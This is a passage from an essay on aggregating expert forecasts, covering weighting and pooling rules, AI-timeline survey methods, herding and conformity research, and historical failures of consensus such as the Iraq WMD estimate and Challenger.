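Cooke replied that this procedure is biased against performance weights, and his later work gives an example. One expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts have equal weight and their combined forecast is 50%. Removing one tail from the record gives the first expert four times the second's weight. The combined forecast for heads becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, which leaves only 32% for the missing tail. Removing a head causes the opposite error. In both cases, the expert who did badly on the removed question gains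 weight just before the combined forecast is tested on it.

In the 13 studies with enough seed questions, Cooke instead split the questions in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weighting did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. Cooke gives the probability of this as 0.0012 if the two methods were equally good, but that is the probability of 21 or more wins. The result still favours performance weighting, although the probability of 20 or more wins is about 0.005, and even that figure treats the two halves of a study as independent.

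*The effect of the number of seed variables* (Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani, 2014) tested every possible split of the seed questions between setting the weights and testing them. Performance weighting outperformed equal weighting in 45 of 62 studies. Colson and Cooke repeated the exercise on their 33 newer studies, and performance weighting did better in 26 when 80% of the seed questions were used to set the weights. These results are unlikely to be due to luck.

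On the held-back questions, performance weighting beat equal weighting by a factor of 1.44 on the product of the calibration and information scores. Its ranges were narrower, which made its information scores about twice as high, but its calibration scores were only about three quarters as high. On the questions used to set the weights, the factor was 3.36. Colson and Cooke consider the loss of calibration small, and for many users it will be, but a safety planner who suffers mainly when the truth falls outside the range might still prefer equal weights. With ten seed questions, using 80% to set the weights leaves only two for the test, which is too few to catch many ranges that are too narrow.

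The advantage of weighting was greater in panels whose best expert was well calibrated. This fits the method, which can only give more weight to good forecasters who are already on the panel. The number of experts and the number of seed questions made no clear difference.

Clemen also asked whether the weights give experts a reason to report honestly on each question. Cooke answered that scoring single forecasts and scoring a whole set are different aims. He imagined two forecasters who each spread 1,000 rain forecasts evenly over ten levels, from 5% to 95%. For the first, it rained on 5% of the "5%" days, 15% of the "15%" days and so on. For the second, it never rained when the forecast was below 50% and always rained when it was above. The first is perfectly calibrated, yet the second has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.165 against 0.335. The second is more useful to someone deciding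 whether to carry an umbrella, but the first is more useful to someone who will put the stated percentages into a risk model, and the Classical Model is built for that user. Clemen's concern still partly applies, because the calibration score depends only on how many answers land in each bin, and an expert could therefore offset one distorted answer with another.

### Five forecasts, several answers

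Even with equal weights, organisers must choose a formula for combining the forecasts. Suppose five testers give probabilities of 1%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80% that AI systems will close at least 90% of the company's tickets for a full month by the end of 2028. The last column of the table shows the result if the most sceptical tester says 0.1% instead of 1%.

| Rule | Result | Result if 1% becomes 0.1% |
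|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 30% | 30% |
| Median | 20% | 20% |
| Mean of log-odds | 19% | 13% |
| Mean of log-odds, extremised by 1.5 | 10% | 5% |

Changing one expert's forecast from 1% to 0.1% barely changes the mean of the group's probabilities, although the second forecast is ten times as confident. It doesn't change the median at all if both values are below it. The analyst can instead average log-odds by converting each probability p to ln(p/(1 − p)), taking the mean and converting back. This gives extreme forecasts more influence, which helps if the expert who made them knows something the others don't, but hurts if that expert is overconfident. A single forecast of 0% would make the group's forecast 0%.

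Extremising then multiplies the average log-odds by a number greater than one, which pushes the result further from 50%. Organisers do this because forecasters may each hold different evidence. Suppose two testers start at even odds, and each then finds a separate piece of evidence that favours the event by four to one. Each will forecast 80%. Someone with both pieces would have odds of 16 to one, or 94%, so the average of 80% is too low. But if both testers found the same piece of evidence, 80% is right and extremising would make the forecast worse. The right multiplier therefore depends on how much information the forecasters share, which a group of colleagues will seldom know. Organisers can estimate the multiplier from past forecasts if enough of them have resolved.

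The gaps are just as large in real surveys. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* asked AI researchers when AI systems with subjective experience will exist. Its fitted forecasts (2025) give a mean probability of 23% by 2030 and a median of 10%. Both are about 50% by 2050, so reporting only that year would hide the difference between the two rules.

Dates are even more sensitive to the choice between mean and median, because they have no upper limit. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. For the year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, the median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. Respondents could also answer "never", which cannot be included in a mean of years.

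### Averaging ranges

One way to combine experts' ranges is to average the lower limits and then the upper limits. In the worked IDEA example, this gave an 80% range of about 24% to 67%. Another way is to turn each tester's answers into a distribution and average the distributions. If we treat the best guesses as medians and spread each tester's probability evenly between the stated points, and out to 0% and 100% at the ends, the combined 80% range becomes about 15% to 73%. This range is wider because it keeps the testers' disagreement about where the answer lies, which averaging the limits removes.

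The difference grows as experts' forecasts move further apart. If one expert is nearly sure of a date between 2028 and 2032, and another of a date between 2048 and 2052, averaging their limits gives 2038 to 2042, a period both consider very unlikely. Averaging their distributions gives two peaks, each with half the probability.

Colson and Cooke explain the effect by noting that averaging quantiles amounts to taking a harmonic mean of the experts' probability densities at matching quantiles, and a harmonic mean stays close to the smallest number in the set. For 0.01 and 0.99, the ordinary mean is 0.5 and the harmonic mean is about 0.02. In 18 of the 33 studies, the calibration score of the quantile average was below 0.05. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) add that combining quantiles causes larger prediction errors when the experts have equal weights, which is when a busy organiser is likely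 to do it. Averaging quantiles is easier, and other researchers have argued that it can be the better choice, but a group whose members already tend to give ranges that are too narrow has little reason to use it.

### How AI Impacts calculates its dates

The most widely quoted dates for advanced AI come from surveys of researchers by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. The 2023 survey gave 2047 as the date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts did not calculate that date by taking the median of the years respondents named.

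In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent and fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's three points. They averaged the resulting curves by applying the mean-of-probabilities rule to each year, then found the year in which the average reached 50%.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tested each step on the same answers. Replacing the gamma curves with flexible curves that pass through each respondent's three points barely changed the combined forecast, even though more than 15% of the gamma fits were extremely poor. A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, so it generally can't pass through three points. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance by 150 years after the survey, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski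 doesn't fully understand why the forecast changed so little, though most of the gamma fits were acceptable.

The other choices moved it much more:

| Calculation from the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, mean of curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean of curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together, median of curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

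(Grace and colleagues published 2116 where Adamczewski's table has 2110.) The last row takes the median instead of the mean and also pools the questions about tasks and occupations. Most of the move from 2047 to 2073 comes from the pooling, since Adamczewski found that his method gives nearly the same 50% dates as the original when he keeps the two questions apart. Pooling the questions and taking the mean would have put the 80% date somewhere between 2110 and 2843. It came out earlier, at 2103, so the median must be responsible. Unlike the mean, the median doesn't reflect the minority who think full automation is centuries away.

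Adamczewski prefers the median mainly because it gives the same curve whether one combines probabilities or years, but he has very low confidence that it is an improvement. He couldn't use the log-odds rule because many respondents had answered 0% or 100%. Averaging the years would have given a useless result. Among people asked when there would be a 50% chance of full automation of labour, the median answer was 70 years away and the mean was about 784,000 years away.

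These choices can matter more than the changes that make the news. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the latest survey, gives 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations. Researchers answered that survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. The date for tasks had moved five years since 2023, while Adamczewski moved the headline date 26 years without any new answers. For the 2022 survey, AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gives 2059 and the later paper by Grace and colleagues gives 2060, perhaps only because of rounding. The five-year change since 2023 may still reflect a real change in opinion, provided the analysts calculated both dates the same way.

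The published charts also have a narrow band around the average curve, which is easy to mistake for the spread of individual forecasts. It shows how precisely the survey measured the average, so it shrinks as more people answer, however much they disagree. A band containing 95% of the individual forecasts would cover almost the whole chart. In Adamczewski's pooled results, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

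### The case for leaving forecasts apart

The experts disagree so much that averaging their forecasts may not make sense. On the occupations question, the forecasts for 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one near zero and the other near certainty.

David Keith pointed out in a 1996 editorial in *Climatic Change* that the share of experts who hold a view does not measure the probability that the view is right. If eight members of a panel accept one theory and two accept another, equal weighting gives the first theory 80% of the weight, and that figure depends on whom the organisers invited. Keith thought it better to look for policies that make sense across the range of expert opinion than to combine the opinions. M. Granger Morgan, who has run expert elicitations on climate and energy for decades, took a similar position in a 2014 article in *PNAS*. He thought combining can be reasonable in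 some cases but makes little sense when experts rely on different models of how the world works.

The two discussion groups in the cyber pilot come close to that case, since they disagreed about whether a model's success at exercises carries over to real malware. An average of their answers follows from neither theory. If the report gives the answers separately, readers can see that finding out whether criminals who use such models succeed more often would help decide between the theories.

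Averaging experts' inputs before using them in a further calculation can also distort the result. Suppose one expert expects 100 attacks with a 10% success rate, and another expects 1,000 attacks with a 50% success rate. The first expert's inputs give 10 successful attacks and the second's give 500, so the mean is 255. Averaging the inputs first gives 550 attacks with a 30% success rate, or 165 successful attacks. This is one reason to draw all the inputs in a run from one expert, as the ransomware study did.

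Adamczewski gives a practical reason to publish a single headline number. He thinks people will remember one whatever the researchers do, so the researchers might as well choose it carefully. He looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven reported at least one of its two forecast dates, and six of those gave only the earlier one, for tasks. Because the two results were published separately, the articles' authors could choose which to report.

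That is a good reason to publish an aggregate and the rule that produced it, but not to withhold the individual forecasts. An average works best when experts agree about how something works but differ over its size, as the testers might over next year's ticket volume. When they disagree about the mechanism, the user can follow Morgan's advice and analyze the decision once for each view. For example, a company deciding whether to train new testers may find that a two-year course pays for itself under every forecast its staff gave, so it doesn't need a combined date. If the course pays for itself only under the later forecasts, the managers need to know who gave those forecasts and why.

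## Why can many people agree and still be wrong?

An organiser can apply any of the combining rules in the previous section without asking why the forecasts are similar. Suppose all ten testers give an 80% chance that AI systems will meet the company's ticket target by the end of 2028. They could have reached that number in at least four ways.

Ten people might agree on a forecast of 80% for any of several reasons. Each may have studied the same good evidence, such as logs showing how many tickets AI agents closed last month. They may all have taken the figure from the same consultant's report, without anyone looking at the logs. If they spoke in turn at a meeting, the later speakers may have gone along with the earlier ones. Several may privately think 30% but would rather not say so in front of a manager who has already promised the savings.

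The agreement supports the forecast only if the testers studied the evidence themselves. Even then, ten people have read one set of logs, so the last few readers mainly confirm that the first few read them correctly. A forecast copied from the report is exactly as good as the report, however many people repeat it. If the testers followed the first speakers, the forecast rests on what those speakers knew, and if they were afraid of the manager, 80% isn't even what they believe. (A later section covers real cases in which people took such agreement for a finding.)

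### How many forecasters is a crowd worth?

If the organiser knows how strongly the forecasters' errors go together, a short calculation shows how much the crowd is worth. Suppose every forecaster's error has the same variance, σ², and the errors of any two forecasters have correlation r. If r is 0, one person's error gives no clue to another's. If r is 1, everybody makes the same error. The variance of the average of n forecasts is then

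σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

The average of m forecasts with independent errors would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasters that the group is worth:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

Here is the result for the ten testers and for a staff survey with 1,334 respondents.

| Correlation of errors, r | 10 testers | 1,334 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,334 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 93 |
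| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

However many people join, the group is equivalent to at most 1/r independent forecasters. At a correlation (r) of 0.1, replacing the ten testers with 1,334 people less than doubles the number of independent forecasters the group is equivalent to. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, credits Hogarth's 1978 work with the general point that a group's average adds less when individual estimates correlate more closely.

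The formula assumes a simple average, errors of equal size, and the same correlation between every pair of people. In a real company, two people on the same team probably share more errors than two people in different offices. The formula also assumes that each person's errors average out to zero over many questions. If all the staff tend to expect new technology too early, that bias stays in the average however many people are asked, and the formula doesn't account for it.

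The bigger difficulty is that organisers rarely know r. To estimate it, they would need the same people's errors on many similar questions that have resolved, and nobody has such a record for the arrival of advanced AI. The spread of the answers doesn't reveal r either, because a shared error shifts everyone's answers together and leaves the gaps between them unchanged. Suppose staff forecasts of a date typically miss by five years, and r is 0.1. An analyst who treats the 1,334 answers as independent will calculate a standard error of about seven weeks, when the correct figure is about 19 months.

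### Cascades

People can behave sensibly and still make correlated errors. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*, describe a cascade as a situation in which it is best for a person to copy what she saw earlier people do and ignore her own information. Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model in the same year.

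Suppose the testers take turns voting yes or no on whether AI will meet the ticket target by the end of 2028, and that both answers seem equally likely at the start. Each tester has privately tried out an AI agent, and each trial points to the right answer 70% of the time. The testers hear one another's votes but know nothing about one another's trials.

1. Asha's trial points to yes, so she votes yes.
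2. Ben's trial also points to yes, so he votes yes. (If it had pointed to no, it would have cancelled out Asha's, and we can assume he would have gone with his own.)
3. Carla's trial points to no. She can infer that the first two pointed to yes, which leaves the odds at seven to three in favour of yes. She votes yes.
4. Dan realises that Carla would have voted yes whatever her trial showed, so her vote tells him nothing. He is in the position she was in, and he votes yes too.

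Everyone after Dan reasons the same way, so the vote would be ten to nil even if the other eight trials all pointed to no. With these numbers, a long enough line of voters will settle on the wrong answer about 16% of the time. If 101 testers instead privately wrote down what their own trials showed, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

Bikhchandani and colleagues argue that a cascade is also fragile. The unanimous vote rests on two trials, so one tester with better evidence could reverse it. That might explain why a team's confident view can flip within a week of a new model's release, although a flip could equally mean that the new model was good evidence.

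Cascades depend on how much each answer reveals. If the testers gave probabilities, Carla would say 70%, but she would have said 93% if her trial had pointed to yes. Dan could therefore work out her trial result from her number, and her information would reach everybody after her. A show of hands would hide that information. People at a real meeting don't calculate like this, but they do hear a colleague say "yes" without learning how close the answer was to "no".

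### Being wrong in company

Carla votes with the others because she thinks they are probably right. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein described a different motive in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990). In their model, some managers are able and some are not, and nobody knows which. Able managers tend to receive similar information because they are observing the same reality, while the others receive noise. An employer who sees two managers make the same choice therefore thinks better of both. The second manager has a reason to copy the first even when her own information points the other way. If both are wrong, the employer may blame bad luck that would have misled any competent manager, but a manager who is wrong alone looks incompetent.

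Judging forecasters by their results would weaken this motive. That is hard to do with a forecast about 2035, because the forecaster's next promotion will depend on what colleagues think of the forecast now, before anyone can check it.

In the best-known experiments on conformity, participants had almost no need for other people's information. Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, placed each of 123 students in a group of seven to nine and asked everyone to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The other members were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The students gave the wrong answer in 36.8% of those rounds, whereas people make mistakes less than 1% of the time without such pressure.

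One opponent had little effect, with errors in 3.6% of answers. Two opponents raised the rate to 13.6% and three to 31.8%, but larger groups made little further difference. A single partner who answered correctly cut errors to about a quarter of the usual level. A dissenting colleague can also be useful without being right, since errors fell to 9% even when the dissenter picked a worse line than the majority.

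Some of the students who gave way had decided that the rest of the group must be correct. Others thought that seeing the lines differently was a defect in themselves and tried to hide it. All of them underestimated how often they had conformed, so an organiser can't learn much by asking staff whether the group has influenced them.

Writers often exaggerate Asch's result. *Manufacturing Pessimism* notes that about two thirds of the answers in the rigged rounds were independent, and roughly a quarter of Asch's students never went along with the group's wrong answers. But the effect has held up. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 202 students in Bern and found errors in 33% of the rigged rounds, or 25% when they paid one Swiss franc for each correct answer. They also cite a review of 44 close replications, in which the average error rate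 was 25%.

The Bern students also answered five political questions after hearing the rest of the group answer. On average, the share who said yes was 38 percentage points higher when the others had all said yes than when they had all said no. Franzen and Mader think this closely matches the result for lines, but the two figures aren't comparable, because the 38 points compare students pressed towards yes with students pressed towards no. The pull from either side alone was presumably smaller. The effect is still large, given that the others were strangers whom the students would probably never see again. Private answers reduce the pressure but don't remove it. Becker describes a 1955 version of Asch's experiment by Deutsch and Gerard, in which anonymous participants conformed much less but still conformed.

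### Seeing other people's numbers

In a Delphi exercise, nobody has to contradict a colleague aloud, but people do see one another's estimates. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested how much harm seeing others' estimates can do on its own in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12, seated them in separate cubicles, and asked six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss police had recorded in 2006. The students answered each question five times and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between answers, they saw the group's average, everyone's estimates, or nothing.

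When students saw other people's estimates, their answers moved much closer together, but the group's accuracy did not improve significantly. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, so an observer typically had to include one more estimate at each end before the range contained it. The students also became more confident than those who had not seen other people's estimates. A manager who received the final answers would have seen closer agreement and greater confidence without a real gain in accuracy.

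The word "undermine" in the title is a little strong, because the group's average didn't get worse. The diversity prediction theorem, which Lorenz and colleagues use, helps show what happened. The squared error of a group's average equals the average of its members' squared errors minus the variance of their estimates. The second estimates in the worked IDEA example were 50, 30, 60 and 30, and we can suppose the true answer is 40.

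| Estimates | Average squared error of the four testers | Variance of their estimates | Squared error of their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 175 | 169 | 6 |
| All move to their mean, 42.5 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| All move to Carla's 60 | 400 | 0 | 400 |

If the testers all move to their mean, their individual estimates become more accurate on average, but the group's mean stays exactly as accurate as it was. An organiser who could have calculated that mean learns nothing from their agreement. If they all move to Carla's estimate, they agree just as perfectly, but the group's estimate becomes far less accurate. The Zurich students were closer to the first pattern. Becker notes that Farrell's later reanalysis of their answers found that individual errors had fallen.

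So the result depends on whose estimate influences the others. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) tested this in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*. As Becker describes it, 1,040 people recruited online were put in networks of 40 and estimated things like the number of sweets in a jar. In half the networks everyone had the same number of contacts, and in the others one randomly chosen person had many more than anyone else. Participants gave one estimate alone, then revised it twice after seeing their contacts' average. Another 320 people revised their estimates without seeing anybody else's.

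In the equal networks, the spread of estimates fell by 43%, about as much as the Zurich study would suggest. But the average individual's error also fell by 23%, and the error of the group's mean fell by 10%. People whose first estimates were accurate tended to change them less, so the rest of the group moved towards their estimates. In the networks with a central person, the outcome depended on that person's first estimate. The error of the mean fell by 43% when that estimate pulled the group towards the truth and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away. The control groups' averages didn't improve significantly, so the chance to revise an estimate can't by itself explain the gain.

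The 10% gain may not be dependable, because it requires accurate people to be the stubborn ones. That seems more likely when people are guessing the number of sweets in a jar than in a debate where the most committed people have made their views public. When Becker ran a similar experiment on financial forecasts, individuals became more accurate but the group's average did not.

### When discussion helps

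A colleague can tell a tester that she has misread the question, which she can't learn from numbers alone. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) describes a test of discussion with a live audience of 5,180 people. Everyone first wrote down answers to eight questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. They then formed groups of five and tried to agree on answers to four of the questions, with one minute for each. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

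The average of four groups' answers had about half the error of the average of 1,400 people's first estimates. This is consistent with the formula for correlated errors, because averaging 1,400 answers removes nearly all the errors that people make separately but leaves the ones they share, and adding more people won't help. The groups' agreed answers were less biased than the averages of their members' first estimates, so the discussion removed some of the shared error. On questions the groups did not discuss, second answers were less than 3% better than first ones. In a follow-up with 100 people in a laboratory, participants said they had mostly shared arguments and reasoned together.

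One or two groups' answers were no better than the average of the same number of people answering alone, but the answers of three or more groups were better. Discussion brought the members of each group closer together but pushed the groups further apart, as it did in the cyber pilot. Combining groups could then cancel out errors that members of one group had talked each other into, which would have been impossible if all 5,180 people had held one conversation. The average of five second-round answers, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of every first estimate in the hall.

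Forecasting teams have done well too. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, competed in a tournament that a research agency for the American intelligence services ran from 2011 to 2015. The project randomly assigned volunteers to forecast world events alone or in online teams. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that, in the first year, the teams were on average 23% more accurate than the people working alone. Team members shared articles and criticised one another's reasoning, but each person kept a separate forecast, which the organisers scored once the outcome was known. Teams of superforecasters did better still, but the organisers had picked the most accurate people for them, so their results are weaker evidence about teamwork.

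Discussion looks less reliable in a larger comparison. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, assigned 4,000 people to groups of 20, which either chatted online for three minutes or exchanged only numbers. The average became more accurate in 54% of the groups that chatted and 45% of those that exchanged numbers. Neither figure is clearly different from the 50% expected by chance.

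The average combines two situations. Discussion helped 69% of the time when most members began on the same side of the group's mean as the truth, but only 40% of the time when most began on the other side. The researchers think this is because discussions tend to follow one influential person, who is more likely to come from the larger side. Groups improved more often when the most talkative member's first estimate lay in the right direction, but talkative people were hardly more accurate than quiet ones. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) used four earlier datasets covering 2,885 people and reached a compatible conclusion, that the effect of concentrating influence in a few people depends on the estimates the group starts with.

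### What separates the good cases from the bad ones

An organiser can't check which side of the mean the truth is on without knowing the answer. But they can see some conditions beforehand, and the experiments point fairly consistently to the same few.

People who know more about a question should have more influence on the group's answer. Discussion helps when somebody has a fact or argument that the others lack but can recognise as good once they hear it, as when Carla told Dan about the repeat tests. It is likely to do harm when the group follows whoever is most senior, confident or talkative. It also can't be relied on when everybody starts with the same plausible mistake. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* found that groups using a version of Delphi easily went wrong on questions that suggest a compelling but false answer, even though they could have deduced the right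 one. Participants who admitted at the start that they were unsure learned more than those who were confident in a wrong answer.

Keeping several groups apart also matters, because their separate errors can cancel and the organiser can see when the groups disagree. Feedback matters too. The Good Judgment teams regularly found out how wrong they had been, and a member who argued well but forecast badly received a poor score.

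A company's staff meet few of these conditions when they forecast advanced AI. They know what the chief executive thinks, they talk across teams, and the answer may be years away. Most of these experiments used strangers and trivia, so we can't use them to estimate the size of the effect in such a company. I don't think a manager can apply the same discount to every consensus, because the weight each one deserves depends on how it arose. If the ten testers each wrote down something near 80% before the meeting, and can cite different tickets, tools and trials as their reasons, their agreement deserves real weight. If their first estimates ran from 20% to 90% and they all settled on 80% after the head of engineering spoke, their agreement mostly reflects the head of engineering's opinion.

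## What has gone wrong when a consensus was treated as an objective finding?

If ten testers repeat the head of engineering's estimate, little harm follows as long as everyone knows where the number came from. But if someone writes "staff see an 80% chance" in a board paper, directors who weren't at the meeting may plan around that figure as if it were a measurement.

Groups with far more at stake have made the mistake of treating a consensus as an objective finding. In each case, it helps to ask what the members individually judged, what the group reported, what the report left out, and how people discovered the omission.

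### Iraq's weapons

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint summary of their views, on Iraq's weapons. They concluded that Iraq had biological weapons, had resumed making chemical ones and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no biological stockpiles, no substantial chemical ones and no attempt to rebuild the nuclear programme after 1991. The Arms Control Association reports that the presidential commission on the failure, chaired by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements.

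The agencies were less united than that suggests. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005) quotes the nuclear judgement as the view of "most agencies", held with "moderate confidence". The judgement rested largely on Iraq's purchases of strong aluminium tubes, which could have been used in centrifuges to enrich uranium. But they had exactly the same dimensions and material as the tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The Department of Energy, which employs centrifuge specialists, doubted that the tubes were for centrifuges. One senior intelligence official later complained that these estimates weight agencies equally, giving the FBI the same vote as the Department of Energy even when one of them clearly knows more.

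An earlier mistake helps explain why the majority was so sure. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the agencies thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the war, they found a programme far more advanced than any of them had suspected. The commission found that analysts then began to assume Iraq had hidden weapons and to look for proof that it had none. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the analysts called this a cover story. Iraq would have said so whether or not it was true, so the statement was not evidence either way. But the analysts also in effect set aside the evidence that the tubes' dimensions matched those of the rockets.

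Policymakers never learned how little evidence there was. Nearly all the agencies' information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The commission also found that a series of daily reports to the president on one topic looked like growing confirmation, even when every report came from the same source. The errors in such reports had a correlation of 1, in the terms of the previous section, so many reports provided no more evidence than one.

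The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report, whose conclusions OnTheIssues reproduces, blamed "group think" and described a "layering" effect, in which analysts built on earlier judgements without carrying their uncertainty forward. Suppose analysts are 80% sure that Iraq bought the tubes for centrifuges, 80% sure that it can build the centrifuges if so, and 80% sure that a bomb will follow if it does. The whole chain has a 51% chance, but an analyst who treats the first two steps as settled will report 80%.

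The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. Senator Jay Rockefeller thought the administration's frightening public statements were themselves pressure. The Carnegie Endowment, which quotes him, adds that officials dropped the agencies' caveats and probabilities when they spoke in public. So uncertainty was lost both inside the agencies and in officials' public statements.

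Recording each analyst's probability would not have exposed the informant Curveball. The commission considered it reasonable to suspect hidden weapons, given Saddam Hussein's past conduct, and other countries' intelligence services suspected them too, so private estimates might all have been high. A list of the sources behind each estimate would have been more useful, because Curveball would have appeared repeatedly.

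### The odds of losing a space shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he found that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and management gave the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

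Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a mission to fail:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure per mission |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The estimate from Rocketdyne's engineers was closer to the managers' than to that of the engineers at Marshall, which doesn't fit the usual account of wise engineers and deluded managers. Averaging the estimates would not have helped NASA either. If the consultant's figure is taken as 1.5%, the mean of the four probabilities is about 1 in 220, and the mean of the log-odds corresponds to about 1 in 2,100.

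The managers' figure didn't come from counting failures. NASA officials wrote that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures among nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rockets. Feynman thought special care might get the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

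Officials also took each safe flight as evidence that the next would be safe. The rubber seals in the booster rockets were not meant to erode at all, but on an earlier flight hot gas had eaten a third of the way through the radius of one. Officials still claimed a "safety factor of three", because in a test a seal had failed only when cut a full radius deep.

Plous notes in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* that Challenger was lost on the shuttle's 25th mission. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, as engineers had estimated, the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights was 22%. If it was 1 in 100,000, the chance was 0.025%. A loss was therefore nearly 900 times as likely under the engineers' figure. A single accident can't establish the rate, but by the time NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, it had lost two in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

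Feynman offered two explanations for management's number. The managers may have quoted it to keep government funding, or they may have believed it, which would mean they had hardly talked to their own engineers. An outsider could not tell which from the official figure. Private, dated estimates from both groups would have shown which explanation was right, and either one would have been a good reason to delay a launch.

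NASA's software group had a separate team test the programmers' code as a hostile customer would, and everyone treated an error found at that stage as very serious. Feynman saw no sign there of the gradual self-deception he had found elsewhere.

### Constants of nature

Budgets and politics are less likely to explain errors in the published speed of light. *Assessing accuracy in measurement* (Grégis, 2018) describes how physicists have combined separate measurements of the fundamental constants into recommended values since 1929. Each laboratory supplies a result with an error bar, and reviewers adjust the results into one agreed set.

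Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, compared old values of physical constants with later ones and found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors. They counted how often a new result fell more than 2.3 of the old standard deviations from the old result. If the error bars were right and the errors were normally distributed, this would happen 2% of the time. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, put the actual rate at between about 10% and 40%. Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, points out that the recommended ranges for the speed of light excluded today's value for more than two decades.

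Measurements from different laboratories can agree and still be wrong if they share an error. Henrion and Fischhoff (2002, a reprint) mention six measurements of a quantity in particle physics, all made before 1973, that agreed reasonably well. Later, more accurate measurements differ from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations, and nobody has found the flaw in the earlier experiments. Physicists did find the cause of the error in Robert Millikan's 1912 value for the charge of the electron, which was off by three standard deviations because he had used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Anyone who used the same figure would have repeated the error, however carefully they ran the rest of the experiment.

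Better instruments didn't eliminate the overconfidence. *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (Shlyakhter, 1994) followed successive measurements of how long a free neutron survives. The measurements moved closer to the modern value, but the error bars also shrank, so the errors remained just as large relative to the stated uncertainty. Similarly, forecasts of American energy use for 1990 were somewhat more accurate when made in 1987 than in 1983, but their ranges were correspondingly narrower.

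An error of more than two standard deviations should occur about 5% of the time. Hammitt and Shlyakhter fitted curves to past errors and estimated the frequency at about 25% for physical measurements and almost 50% for forecasts of population and energy use. The second figure is less certain, because the energy forecasters never said how probable their ranges were and Shlyakhter had to assume 68%. Even so, people forecasting a new technology are probably no better at judging their own uncertainty than physicists, who can repeat a measurement and check one another's apparatus.

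### The missing ice

Physicists had at least tried to state their whole uncertainty, but the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) left a large part of its own out of the main projection in its 2007 report. The summary for policymakers projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. That range came from models and did not cover the possibility that ice sheets in Greenland and West Antarctica would begin to slide into the sea much faster.

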